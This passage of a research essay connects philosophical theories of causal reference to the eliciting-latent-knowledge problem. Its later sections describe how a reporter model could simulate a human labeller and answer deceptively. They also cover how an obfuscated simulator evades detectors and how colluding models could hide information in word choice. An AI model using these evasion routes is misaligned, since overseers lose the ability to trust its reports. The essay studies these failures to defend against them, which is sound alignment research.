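Yablo's proportionality condition compares more and less specific versions of the same property. Scarlet is a way of being red, but a picture of a diamond is not a way of being a diamond, so the condition can't be used to choose between links in the causal chain. One could extend it by requiring cause and effect to vary together, but this would favour the picture and the belief over the diamond, because they vary with the label even when someone has tampered with the picture. Proportionality might even favour "a diamond or a convincing fake picture" over "a diamond", since either would have produced the "yes". Yablo's defenders can reply that diamonds and fake pictures, unlike scarlet and crimson, are not varieties of one property.

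Contrastive accounts of explanation, such as Peter Lipton's, start from the observation that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, for example why the labeller answered "yes" instead of "no". In an ordinary case, "because the diamond was there" and "because the picture showed one" are both good explanations. In a tampering case the diamond wasn't there, so a good explanation has to mention the screen, the picture or the labeller's belief.

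| Account of explanation | Ordinary case | Tampering case |
|---|---|---|
| Difference under intervention | Diamond, picture and belief tie | Screen, picture or belief |
| Proportionality, extended across links | Diamond, picture and belief tie | Picture or belief |
| Contrast | Depends on the alternatives; can be the diamond | Screen, picture or belief |

Of the three, only contrast can single out the diamond, at least in ordinary cases, but someone has to choose which alternatives to compare. The natural answer is the diamond if the alternatives are rooms with and without diamonds, but the belief if they are attentive and careless labellers.

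In *A Theory of Reference*, from his Gifford Lectures, Putnam uses this dependence on human interests to object to Fodor, who wanted to explain reference in terms of causes and had proposed a way of ranking them. Suppose John ignores his doctor's advice about food and exercise, has high blood pressure, and suffers a heart attack. People who wonder what would have happened if he had followed the advice will name his habits as the cause, while those who wonder what would have happened with normal blood pressure will name the blood pressure. Similarly, when a pressure cooker explodes, people blame the stuck valve and not the lack of a hole elsewhere in the pot, although a hole would also have prevented the explosion. Being interested in something involves thinking about it, so Putnam concludes that the ordinary notion of a cause already relies on the "aboutness" that Fodor wanted it to explain.

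This is a strong objection to Fodor's project, but it applies less strongly to the vault's builders, who don't need to explain reference from scratch. They could stipulate that the alternatives are states of the room. But they would then have to identify which of the predictor's variables represent states of the room, and the problem arose because they don't know how to do that.

### Why the link exists at all

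Fred Dretske suggested another sense in which a distant cause can explain what a nearer one cannot. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, illustrates the idea with someone who fetches a milking stool whenever the thought COW occurs. The immediate cause of the movement is a physical state of the brain, which screens off the cow. That state leads to fetching a stool and not a saddle because, in the past, fetching the stool was useful when there was a cow and not when there was a horse. Dretske called the brain state a triggering cause and the history with cows a structuring cause, which explains why the brain state is connected to that movement.

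In the vault example, the rule would then select whatever originally made beliefs like the labeller's lead to the word "diamond", rather than the cause of Tuesday's "yes". The labeller's belief on Tuesday can't explain that connection.

Whether the answer is diamonds depends on what made the labeller succeed in the past. Someone who wants milk needs a real cow, not a picture of one, and a machinist whose drill works only with a real diamond tip has a similar history with diamonds. But a child who learns the word from a parent earns approval when the stone looks like a diamond to the parent, and a paid labeller may earn a bonus for agreeing with a supervisor. In those histories, the reward again depends on what someone believes about the stone. Dretske's distinction therefore helps most where people have used diamonds for something, and a record of labels alone would not contain that information.

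### Pointing at a sample

In Kripke's account, naming begins when someone points at a thing and gives it a name. Philosophers who developed the account found a similar problem at this step, which they call the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, explains it with the philosopher Michael Devitt's cat, Nana. Someone might name Nana on seeing only part of her as she peers around a corner. The account then has to explain why "Nana" names the whole cat and not the visible part or the cat at that moment. Likewise, someone who introduces the word "horse" by pointing at a horse is also pointing at a mammal and a vertebrate.

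In these examples, a sample is several things at once, but the problem also arises along the causal chain. A person who points at a diamond and says "let's call that a diamond" is in contact with the stone through its glittering appearance, and with that appearance through a visual impression. Pointing doesn't settle which of the three gets the name. In the vault, labelling each video is like another naming ceremony, with a camera image added to the chain.

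Devitt and Kim Sterelny responded by adding some description to the causal theory. On their view, the person naming the sample must think of it under a general category, such as "animal" or "material object". This would rule out links of the causal chain such as appearances and impressions, which are not material objects. But the term "material object" must get its own reference somehow, and if it does so through another act of naming, the problem returns. Jutronić objects that the causal theory then depends on an unexplained ability to think about one thing and not another, which is the ability the theory was meant to explain.

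The added description would still be progress in the vault case. Finding "material object in the room" in the predictor is probably easier than finding "diamond", and it might need to be done only once for many words. The description would not exclude a plastic fake on the pedestal, but Kripke's requirement that a diamond be of the same kind as most of the samples might.

Richard Miller tried to solve the problem without appealing to any description. He proposed that a sample grounds a word for a kind when, by being a member of that kind, it gives the speaker a reliable ability to recognise other members. A kangaroo is also a marsupial, but the speaker acquires from it the ability to recognise kangaroos. Jutronić objects that the animal is both a kangaroo and a marsupial, so nothing in the encounter singles out one kind over the other.

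Miller's proposal gives a worse result when applied along the chain. His test is to imagine the sample with one property and without the other. A piece of glass that looked exactly like the diamond would have given the speaker the same ability, while a diamond that looked like coal would have given them a different one. The test therefore selects the appearance. Someone who is regularly fooled by good fakes has learned to recognise the look of diamonds more reliably than diamonds themselves.

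### Quine's rabbit and Davidson's reply

The best-known dispute about where on the causal chain meaning lies is between W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) imagines a linguist who studies an unknown language with no interpreter or dictionary. A speaker agrees to the sentence "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, and the linguist considers translating it as "Rabbit". Vilardo (2022), in *Between the Proximal and the Distal*, draws attention to Quine's view that the linguist has to match the stimulation of the senses, not the animals, because a counterfeit rabbit could produce the same stimulation and the same agreement. A real rabbit in bad light might not produce agreement.

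Quine's counterfeit rabbit is an example of tampering. He groups a speaker's response to the fake with ordinary responses to rabbits, because the stimulation is the same. Davidson called this a proximal theory because it ties meaning to causes near the speaker. Applied to the vault, it would select something close to the camera picture. Davidson preferred a distal theory, on which two speakers' sentences mean the same if the same objects and events cause the speakers to agree or disagree with them.

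His main argument was that the proximal theory leads to scepticism. As Greimann (2005) summarises it, the linguist could interpret a speaker correctly and yet conclude that the speaker was massively mistaken about the world. Two people might receive the same stimulation from entirely different surroundings. Each would think the other was deceived, and would then have reason to wonder whether they were deceived too. The vault's labellers could be deceived in this way if every camera had a screen over it.

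The philosopher Lars Bergström defends Quine in *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*. He argues that it is a mistake to assume two people could have the same stimulation, because no two people share sensory receptors.

Davidson also argued that anyone who matches different people's stimulations by their causes has in effect adopted a distal theory. Bergström answers that a speaker's own stimulations can still determine how that speaker uses a sentence, whatever causes them.

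Bergström also raises cases that are difficult for the distal theory. A man looks out of the window, sees water falling and says "It's raining", when in fact someone is watering the lawn. The cause is a hose, but the sentence still means that it is raining. In another case, a person starts to call green things "red", perhaps because strange spectacles make green objects produce the stimulations that red ones used to produce. The distal theory seems to imply that the person's word "red" now means "green". Bergström finds it more natural to say that the word has kept its meaning and the person is now wrong about colours. A vault with a permanent screen over its camera lens would raise the same question, and it would be odd if "diamond" gradually came to mean the picture on the screen.

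The distal theory also has to specify how far back along the causal chain to go, since the chain doesn't begin with the rabbit. If the right cause is the one the sentence is about, the theory presupposes what it should explain. Bergström suggests that Davidson could choose the nearest cause that is publicly observable and salient to the people involved. This works well for a rabbit in a field. In the vault, however, the footage is also publicly observable, and it is nearer to the labellers than the diamond. Only salience could then favour the diamond, on the grounds that people who watch the footage attend to the room and not the monitor. Relying on salience brings back the human interests that Putnam found in the notion of a cause.

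Quine later moved to what he called an intermediate position. He gave up the idea that speakers must share stimulations, and explained their agreement by saying that natural selection had produced a harmony between their standards of similarity. He claimed that his view of meaning was as distal as Davidson's, because sentences such as "Rabbit" concern the outside world. Vilardo argues that Quine's main interest was in how sensory evidence leads to science, and that he never directly answered Davidson's question about what determines the meaning of an utterance. The vault's builders need an answer to that question, because an account of how labellers arrive at "yes" is not enough to determine when "yes" is true.

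### A bad rule or a missing ingredient

When a selection rule picks out the belief instead of the fact, the rule may simply be too crude. "Diamond" doesn't mean "what I believe to be a diamond". A buyer who learns that a stone is glass says "I thought it was a diamond, but I was wrong." If the word meant what the buyer believed to be a diamond, the buyer would have been right. Two jewellers who seemed to disagree about a stone would both be right, and so would not really disagree. A rule that selects the belief is therefore wrong, and the sensible response is to look for a better one. Roche and Sober take this attitude to their own results. They compare causal theories of meaning to a research programme in biology, which nobody should abandon just because it hasn't yet solved some problem.

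On a more pessimistic reading, causal facts alone never determine which link in the causal chain a word refers to. The philosopher Frances Egan, in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, holds that no existing theory based on information or biological function picks out contents as precise as those people ascribe to thoughts. The relations these theories use connect a thought both with cows and with brief stages in the lives of cows. Bergström goes further and suggests that in some of the cases that divide Quine and Davidson, there is no real fact for them to disagree about.

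The evidence doesn't show that a causal theory can never pick out the fact instead of the belief. Roche and Sober's proofs cover a large family of theories that use only probabilities, and even within that family the original tests don't rule out one peculiar measure. Egan's remark is about current theories. Putnam's argument shows that the everyday notion of a cause depends on interests, which leaves open whether a more technical notion could succeed.

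Still, the fact that "diamond" refers to diamonds doesn't give us a rule for finding them. The two readings are compatible, since the word could refer to diamonds partly because of what its users care about. The builders of the vault could then legitimately add information about those interests, such as a preference for causes outside the labeller's head. They would have to express it in a form that applies to the predictor's variables and check that it rules out disjunctions that match the labeller's belief.

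## Penalising complexity, computation and dependence on late variables

The vault's builders might want a reporter that answers from causes outside the labeller's head, but they don't know which of the predictor's variables describe what is inside it. They can measure other things, such as the reporter's size, its running time, and how much of the predictor's computation must finish before it can answer. Training can then minimise a penalty for wrong answers plus a penalty on the measured quantity. If the labels are flawless, the direct translator and the human simulator answer equally well in training, so even a tiny extra penalty determines which one is selected. Theorem 5.2 of Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule out this kind of training, because it favours some capable reporters over others.

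### Two routes to the labeller's belief

A reporter can arrive at the labeller's belief in two ways. It can reuse the predictor's model of how people think, since the predictor needs some such model to forecast a world with people in it. Or it can use its own copy of human reasoning to work out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude.

Paul Christiano's post *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* argues that a good enough predictor already represents the people who produce the training data. A reporter that predicts human answers therefore only has to point to one fairly simple part of the predictor, the answer that will go into the training set. A direct translator, by contrast, needs rules that connect words with the predictor's variables, and the meanings of a whole language contain a lot of incompressible information. As an illustration, the post supposes that predicting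 human answers takes 1,000 bits and answering honestly takes 10,000.

Christiano's next post on the subject, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, is about answering questions by working from the video. An honest AI needs a dictionary that turns each state of its own model into a state of the human's model. An AI that answers as a human would can instead generate the video and look for a state of the human's model that would have produced it. This requires only the human's assumptions about how the world usually behaves and what each state looks like on camera. Christiano argues that this method may be simpler than the dictionary, even for an AI that has no other use for a model of people.

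Christiano and colleagues regard a reporter that simulates people from the video as the harder case. If developers stop a reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people, it can still simulate people by itself, and that may be simpler than translating. To prevent this, developers would need to exploit some difference other than simplicity, and in most other respects the two kinds of human simulator behave alike. The video case also requires fewer assumptions, because it doesn't depend on the predictor modelling people.

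### Complexity

The most obvious penalty is on the reporter's complexity, which could be measured by the number of bits needed to describe it. A human simulator has to contain everything a person knows about how the world works, whereas a direct translator only has to specify where each human concept is in the predictor. Developers could increase this advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator would then need to locate only one concept, but the simulator would still need the whole human model.

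The trouble is that the human model has a fixed size and the predictor doesn't. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room when the predictor models the world with low-level physics. If the predictor works with molecules, the translator has to define a person in terms of molecules. If it works with atoms or fields, the definition gets longer, and at some point it is longer than a complete description of human reasoning.

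They make this precise with the game of life. Their predictor tracks every cell, but the people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block of the grid. From changes in these counts, people have inferred that there are several types of object. An object of type D adds five to the count and moves diagonally at speed one. Type E adds 13 and moves in a straight line at speed two. People call anything more confusing "active" or "stable", and they know that an active region emits a D on about 2% of steps.

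Suppose someone asks whether there is a D at a certain place. The direct translator adds up the probability of all the predictor's possible histories that contain the exact pattern of cells for a D at that place. The human simulator extracts the totals and works out which objects a person would infer from them. So the translator has to store each object's pattern, while the simulator has to store the table of how objects behave.

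The translator needs very little space to store a five-cell pattern. If E were a spaceship made of a million cells, the translator would have to store all million, while the table might still need only the entry "moves in a straight line at speed two". The translator's description grows in proportion to the number of cells and the table grows more slowly, so the human simulator is simpler for large enough objects. It can also be faster, because the translator has to check every cell.

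This example shows that a complexity penalty can fail, but not that it would fail for a diamond in a real neural network. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example is unrealistic, and that nobody could extend it forever in a world of finite complexity. They want a method that works however the predictor thinks, so one coherent counterexample is enough to reject a proposal. A developer with a particular predictor would want to know how long the translation is, and Christiano and colleagues think it may already be quite long for existing models.

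### Computation time

A penalty on running time relies instead on the direct translator having less to compute. To answer even one question, a human simulator has to go through a person's reasoning about the whole video. The direct translator can look up the result of reasoning the predictor has already done. As predictors become more powerful, they do more of this reasoning in advance, so the translator's advantage could grow.

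But looking up the result can be slow too. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables and the answer depends on many of them, the translator may need more time than a simulated person. Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator would be slower than the translator if training included problems that were hard for a person to reason through and easy for the predictor. Such problems are difficult to find. An encrypted message is hard for a person to read, but it may be equally hard for the predictor, in which case neither reporter gets the answer. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation than complexity, because they can't rule out that translating would be the fastest method on a cleverly chosen training set.

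### Late variables and the patient robber

The camera picture is the last thing the predictor computes. A human simulator needs the picture, whereas a direct translator can use the earlier variables that describe the diamond. So developers could penalise the reporter for all the computation the predictor must do to produce the variables the reporter uses. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself.

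Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, and hours later the screen rips on camera. If the predictor works through events in order, the direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as it leaves the room. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out whether the video will contain a clue. In this case the penalty on late variables favours the direct translator, as intended.

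Christiano and colleagues then describe a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens. The robber is very competent and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Just after the tampering, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the robber will take the diamond, but it can already establish that nobody watching will believe it is gone. The direct translator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the diamond will stay. A reporter can finish sooner if it answers "yes" once it is clear either that the diamond will stay or that the human will think so, but that answer is wrong when the robber takes the diamond.

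The shortcut can be an advantage in training without causing any errors. Suppose a camera freezes while the diamond sits undisturbed. The human's belief is settled when the camera freezes and the diamond's safety only at the end, but both give the correct answer, "yes". On the label chain, tampering directly causes the picture, so it can determine the picture and the belief while the fact is still open. A variable that comes later on the chain therefore isn't always computed later.

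Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's early 2022 contest for solutions proposed other ways to limit what the reporter reads. The center's *ELK prize results* explains that each has a similar weakness. A reporter that chooses what to read can use the robber shortcut. A reporter restricted to a fixed set of variables may be unable to answer, because a predictor might store facts as a list of sentences in no predictable place. Developers could also give many reporters random subsets of the variables, hoping that some subset allows translation but not simulation. But if simulation needs far fewer variables than translation, nearly every subset large enough for translation will also allow simulation.

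### Working with too many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might test for a diamond by checking whether the 38th variable equals the 187th, which would be meaningless in a predictor that arranged its variables differently. A human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a penalty that grows with the number of predictors for which a reporter gives plausible answers. In practice, training would search for a simpler predictor that the reporter also works with, and penalise the reporter more the simpler that predictor was.

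There is a good reason for this penalty besides excluding human simulators. A translator takes many bits to specify because it describes how human concepts are built out of the predictor's variables. But someone who knew the human's model and the translator would also know a lot about the predictor. The translator could therefore shorten the description of the predictor, and might save as many bits as it adds.

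A human simulator can get around the penalty by memorising what the predictor should look like. Before each answer, it checks a few of the predictor's details at random. If they are wrong, it outputs nonsense, and if they are right, it answers as a human would. It then works with only one predictor, so it receives the lowest possible penalty. Memorising the predictor takes few extra bits if the predictor is simple to describe, such as a physics simulation with a huge number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

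One objection is that no predictor of the human world could be that simple, because it has to describe people as well as atoms. Christiano and colleagues reply that this doesn't help the translator. The human simulator describes how people answer questions just as fully, so it shortens that part of the predictor's description by just as much. They lean towards this view but don't consider it settled.

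### Comparing answers across many cases

A human simulator gives a believable answer in each case, whether or not its answers are consistent with each other. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which this shows up statistically. A robber always tries to steal the diamond. The vault usually has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems wrong. But some action sequences repeatedly access one place in memory, which raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor accounts for this effect, which people don't know about.

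Among these action sequences, the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, and thinks it very unlikely that both happened. The human simulator therefore reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, but a chance of less than 1% that both are true. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%. The direct translator treats them as independent because they are independent in the predictor's model. Developers could penalise reporters whose answers treat tampering and a safe diamond as almost mutually exclusive.

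A cheating reporter could start from the human simulator's answers and adjust them to remove the pattern. Finding where people's expectations are wrong might require running the predictor many times. But a model only twice the size of the human's might reveal many of the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human's model, running this smaller model takes comparatively little computation. Christiano and colleagues say their argument against consistency checks is far from conclusive. They compare the checks with a result in complexity theory, where a weak verifier can confirm far more by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. To deceive the verifier, the provers would have to agree in advance on answers that are consistent for every possible pair of questions.

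Christiano and colleagues are particularly optimistic about combining penalties on computation time and on late variables with consistency checks. This combination could make translation a necessary part of the best strategy, alongside shortcuts like the one in the robber case, even if it doesn't make honesty the best strategy. Developers could then try to learn the translation and the shortcuts as separate pieces of information that a person could use, and discard the shortcuts. They think the chance of improving the penalties that much is below 50%. They are probably most excited about a vaguer approach, which examines why a reporter's answers are consistent.

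If they had to protect a real vault tomorrow, they would train many reporters under different penalties and reject any plan if even one reporter warned of tampering. A reporter that goes wrong outside its training has most likely become something like a human simulator, which doesn't warn of tampering that a human would miss. So a lone warning is worth taking seriously, unless training has rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing.

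### What a penalty costs when labels contain errors

These penalties break a tie between two reporters whose answers are equally good. When the labels contain successful fakes, the belief variable fits them better than the fact does, and the penalty must outweigh that advantage. Both can be measured in bits. Each extra bit in a concept's description halves its prior probability, and each bit it saves in encoding the labels doubles its odds. If the belief concept takes K more bits to describe than the fact and saves 0.065 bits per label, as in the vault example, its better fit offsets its longer description after K/0.065 labels. For K = 100,000, that is about 1.5 million labels.

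About 31,000 of those labels would come from successful fakes. If fakes fooled the labeller only once in every million labels, the belief would save about 0.0000065 bits per label, and it would take about 15 billion labels to offset its extra complexity. Careful labelling and a complexity penalty therefore strengthen each other. Developers could also apply the penalty to every label instead of once, as the pseudocode in Christiano and colleagues' report does. The savings would then never offset the penalty, provided the belief's extra complexity added more than 0.065 bits per label.

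All of this depends on K being positive, and K can be much smaller if the reporter reuses the predictor's model of the labeller. A reporter that had to build that model from nothing might need the full 100,000 bits. If the predictor already contained most of it and the reporter needed only another 5,000 bits, about 77,000 labelled cases would offset them. With Christiano's illustrative figures of 1,000 bits for human answers and 10,000 for honest ones, K is minus 9,000, so the belief variable starts ahead. Flawless labels would not reduce that lead, and a heavier complexity penalty would increase it.

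Corrected labels could make up the 9,000-bit difference. Suppose a fake fools the ordinary labeller, but careful investigators find the truth and record "no". With a slip rate of 1%, each such label favours the fact over the ordinary labeller's belief by about 6.6 bits, so about 1,360 of them would be enough. But the reporter might learn to predict the investigators. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* gives an illustrative figure of 2,000 bits for predicting them, still far fewer than honesty requires.

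The post's main idea is to make honest answering "pay for itself". The model learns to produce both honest answers and predictions of human answers, and it learns them before it learns how people behave. Let N be the size of the whole world model in bits. The first stage specifies half the world model and both ways of answering, for N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage fills in the rest, including the people, but considers only versions in which the two kinds of answer agree on the training questions. Among randomly chosen models of people, perhaps one in 2^10,000 would use words correctly enough for this. Ruling out the others saves 10,000 bits, so the total is:

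(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

That is exactly the penalty for predicting human answers alone. The scheme removes the belief variable's advantage without giving the fact one, and Christiano thinks it can't do better than that. He relies on the corrected labels to favour the fact, under what he calls a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions".

The scheme has a problem when the reporter works from the video. The honest model then has to specify the dictionary, while the competing model has to specify the human's picture of the world. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* argues that the picture may well take fewer bits, because people arrived at it by looking for simple explanations of what they see, and nothing similar keeps the dictionary simple. Developers could make the observations harder to simulate by having AI assistants design increasingly ingenious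 sensors, but Christiano suspects that a reporter could summarise the sensors without modelling them in detail. He expects this approach to give the honest model a modest, fixed advantage at most, unless the sensors become impossible to fool.

### Forbidding paths through the human

Yudkowsky considered a more direct restriction. The AI would look for a simple relation between the strawberry on the pedestal and the button press, and developers would forbid any relation that passed through the AI's model of User2 or the force on the button. They would identify the forbidden parts as too complicated, or too far downstream, by the standards of the AI's own model. He thought the machine learning methods of the time might be enough to start on this.

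The ban stops the learner from using a ready-made model of User2, but User2's psychology still predicts the labels better than strawberries do. Yudkowsky expected that psychology to return as a very complicated property of the object. "Red, with seeds on the outside" is a property of a strawberry, and so is "reflects light in a pattern that a visual system with the following wiring would classify as a strawberry", followed by a description of User2's wiring. The second property belongs to the object on the pedestal and involves no forbidden variable, but a good plastic strawberry also has it. He treated this as a case of a general problem called the nearest unblocked strategy, in which an optimiser whose best solution is forbidden finds the most similar one that is still allowed.

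The ban raises K from the number of bits needed for a pointer to the number needed for a second copy of User2. That increase can be large, and it may be enough when labelling errors are rare. But if errors are regular, predicting them will eventually save more bits than the copy adds, and a more capable AI may find a shorter way to write the copy.

Yudkowsky suggested several safeguards. An algorithm might recognise when the strawberry variable begins to contain information that belongs to User2, or strong regularisation might collect everything about User2 in one place. Regularisation favours a single copy of User2 because one copy is simpler than two. But the ban encourages a second copy by making it the only usable one.

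Another safeguard is to wait until the AI has learned the strawberry concept well and then forbid the concept from becoming more complex. Enough additional labels can outweigh a complexity penalty, but not a fixed limit. The timing would be delicate, because the AI must first learn enough to tell strawberries from good imitations. The limit would also fail in cases like the million-cell spaceship, where the human's way of thinking is simpler than the thing itself. Yudkowsky also hoped that the AI's causal model might be too coarse for a model of human psychology to be hidden inside "strawberry" without visibly affecting learning.

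He proposed testing all this in a toy model, with a simulated User2 who makes regular mistakes and a button that the AI can press itself. Some of the mistakes and some ways to reach the button would appear only after training, to imitate an AI that gains new abilities.

### Looking for a hidden human simulator

The contest drew 197 proposals, and the Alignment Research Center awarded $274,000 for 56 of them. One proposal, "mind-blindness", received an honourable mention. It involves training a separate model to predict how a person would explain an answer, then training a detector to reconstruct that model's internal state from the reporter's. The reporter is penalised whenever the detector succeeds. The entrant argued that a deceptive reporter could easily pretend to be bad at predicting people, but that it would be harder to simulate a person while hiding every internal sign of doing so.

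The Alignment Research Center's counterexample to all proposals of this type is an obfuscated human simulator. Programmers can scramble a program so that it gives the same outputs but its inner workings are very hard to use for anything else. Many researchers think that an extreme form of scrambling, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible, but much weaker scrambling would defeat the contest entries. A scrambled human simulator is somewhat larger and slower than a plain one. If translation is far more complex than simulation, the scrambled simulator is still smaller and faster than the translator, and the detector misses it. The same trick defeats a penalty on reporters that developers could easily adapt to work with many predictors.

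Even without scrambling, mind-blindness penalises the honest reporter too. In the vault example, the labeller's belief matches the fact in 98% of cases, so any reporter that represents whether the diamond is there also carries a lot of information about what the labeller believes.

Other entrants looked for a desirable property that only honest answers would have. A human simulator gives identical answers for two situations with identical videos, so one idea was to reward answers that vary with the predictor's state. But a reporter can earn that reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among the explanations a person would consider possible. A better idea was to reward answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. But the reporter and the second AI could develop a code that hides the useful information in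 the reporter's choice of words, or in answers that nobody can check.

Sam Marks proposed that the reporter's answers should change gradually as the world does. Suppose a thief puts up the fake screen faster with each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. Very little has changed between the last two attempts, yet the human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe". Looking for such jumps is an appealing way to recognise a simulator, but it requires a measure of how much the world has changed. The predictor's state may not provide one, because if the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but describes a very different world.

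Other entrants wanted to start with a simple predictor, for which translation might be the easiest way to answer questions, and update the reporter in small steps as the predictor grew. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a model which is honest early in training will stay honest because each update is small. The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a completely new way of representing the world, as when someone who has tracked single cells in the Game of Life starts to track gliders. The reporter's existing translation doesn't cover the new concepts, and adding a human simulator for them may be easier than learning to translate them. The reporter would then be honest about only some things.

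Several proposals would train the reporter on a series of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that it extends the series to the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* takes a similar approach with language models, telling the model during training how good the oversight is and asking it in deployment for answers suited to an ideal evaluator. The contest organisers objected that the reporter might learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat better than any in training, who could still miss some tampering. If each label comes with a score for the evaluator's quality, the reporter might learn how labels arise at each score, and then behave unpredictably at a score no real evaluator could reach.

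### Going back too far

A rule that favours early variables can also select the strawberry farm instead of the strawberry. The farm sorts the training cases just as well if every real strawberry came from a farm and no imitation did, and the predictor may compute the farm before the strawberry.

Labels offer some protection against selecting the farm, but not against selecting the belief variable. The strawberry screens off the farm from the label, so the farm can never predict labels better than the strawberry does, and a single home-grown strawberry with a "yes" label counts against the farm. The penalty on late variables therefore has to be large enough to outweigh the labels when the strawberry is compared with the belief, but small enough for the labels to outweigh it when the strawberry is compared with the farm.

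In the vault example, an earlier cause might be whether the diamond was there last night. Suppose it was already missing last night in 9% of training cases, a thief took it this morning in another 1%, and fakes fool the labeller equally often in both situations. Predicting the labels only from whether the diamond was there last night gives an average loss of 0.188 bits per label. Predicting them from whether it is there now gives 0.146 bits, so the present fact is the better predictor by 0.042 bits per label.

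Suppose the reporter incurs a fixed penalty for each link it moves down the chain. The penalty must be more than 0.065 bits per label to stop the reporter from moving from the diamond to the picture, because in this example the picture determines the belief. But it must be less than 0.042 bits per label to let the reporter move from last night to now, so no fixed penalty can do both.

Different training cases would help. If thieves took the diamond this morning in 5% of cases and it was already missing in another 5%, the labels would favour the present fact over last night's by 0.168 bits. Any penalty between 0.065 and 0.168 bits would then select the present fact. Developers can include such cases for the causes they think of, for example by adding thefts at every hour and strawberries from gardens. But they would need to know what counts as a link in the predictor. If the predictor divided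 the night into a thousand steps, a fixed penalty per step would add up to a very large penalty for using the diamond's state this morning.

A workable stopping rule must exclude everything downstream of the fact, including the picture, the belief, the button press and every disguised copy of them. These fit the labels better than the fact does, so the labels can't provide the grounds for excluding them. Upstream of the fact, the rule can rely on the labels, provided the training cases separate the fact from its usual causes and the penalty doesn't outweigh the resulting difference in fit. Yudkowsky mentions a cautious alternative that avoids choosing a link in the causal chain. The AI would keep as much of the original situation as possible, for example by fetching the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. This is safe for errands, but it doesn't settle questions about a diamond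 in circumstances that never arose in training.

The right place to stop can also depend on why people are asking. Christiano and colleagues discuss an AI that builds a strawberry atom by atom. Whether the result counts as a strawberry may have no clear answer, so they suggest asking where it came from. A normal strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed of another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. People may want to know about the manufactured strawberry's origin, in which case a rule that stopped at the object itself would stop too soon.

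## Treating labels as fallible reports from several sources

The label chain is a single path, so everything between the diamond and the label fits the label at least as well as the diamond does. But a diamond usually leaves more than one trace. People can look at the stone, weigh it or try to scratch glass with it, and several people can do so separately. Each trace reaches a report by its own path, and all the paths start at the diamond. This suggests restricting the rule in another way, by choosing the cause that many different paths share. The rule would then pass over a screen over the lens, which affects only the camera's path, and one person's belief, which affects only that person's report.

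### One snake, several signs

In 1986 Fred Dretske used this idea to explain how perception can be about distant objects. In Garson's description of the proposal, a kangaroo rat can both see and hear a rattlesnake, and either the sight or the sound is enough to put the rat's brain into a certain state. Because either one can produce the state alone, the state can't be about the image on the retina or the sound in particular, but the snake is a cause common to both. Garson says the proposal doesn't help with an organism that has only one way to detect something, such as a bacterium that finds north with an internal magnet.

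A second route from the snake to the rat's brain state also changes the probabilities. On the single chain that Roche and Sober studied, the image on the rat's retina screens off the snake. With two routes, it doesn't, because even when the rat sees nothing, a snake makes the brain state more likely, since the rat may hear it. But the image and the sound together do screen off the snake, so a critic can say that the state is about "a snake-like image or a snake-like sound". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a general form of this worry, in which a thought that seems to be about dogs is really about some complex function of everything between the dog and the thought.

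Peter Schulte's 2018 solution relies on constancy mechanisms, which keep a perception steady while the input to the senses varies. An approaching tennis ball seems to stay the same size although its image on the retina grows, and white paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room. Many different retinal images can produce the same perceived size, so Schulte concludes that the perception is about the ball's real size. To rule out the possibility that it is about a long list of alternative images, he adds that a perception is about its most natural normal cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. If several causes are equally natural, he chooses the nearest.

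Garson objects that constancy mechanisms are only one way for many inputs to produce one state. They seem to work within a single sense, whereas Dretske's account also covers a rat that both sees and hears. Schulte could reply that he wants to explain only perceptions within one sense. Garson prefers Dretske's more general account, and points out that Dretske supported it with the same argument Schulte gives for constancy mechanisms. He also finds the naturalness condition ad hoc.

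Dretske gave another argument against the view that the state is about a list of images and sounds. Some animals can learn new signs, so a kangaroo rat might come to recognise a rattlesnake by its smell. Any fixed list would then be incomplete, but the snake would still be the common cause. Garson adds that the rat's mechanism has the function of responding to whatever signs the rat learns, so the state was never about any particular list. This is his reply to the possible objection that the state is about one list before the rat learns the smell and a longer list afterwards.

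For the vault, Dretske's answer is more useful than Schulte's. Whether a cause counts as disjunctive depends on the vocabulary, and in the predictor's vocabulary "a diamond" might require a longer list than "pixels like these". But people's use of "diamond" does resemble the rat's learning. Jewellers keep inventing tests without supposing that each one changes the word's meaning, and a fake that passes all of today's tests may fail a future one.

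Still, when one person does the labelling, all the routes meet again in a single belief before they reach the label. A labeller might watch the footage, read a scale and talk to a guard, but the label depends only on the belief they form. Dretske doesn't face this problem, because he wants to explain the meaning of the state where the routes meet. In the vault, the rule could select that belief instead of the diamond. Sharper senses don't remove this possibility, so the rule needs more than one labeller.

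### Two people and a table

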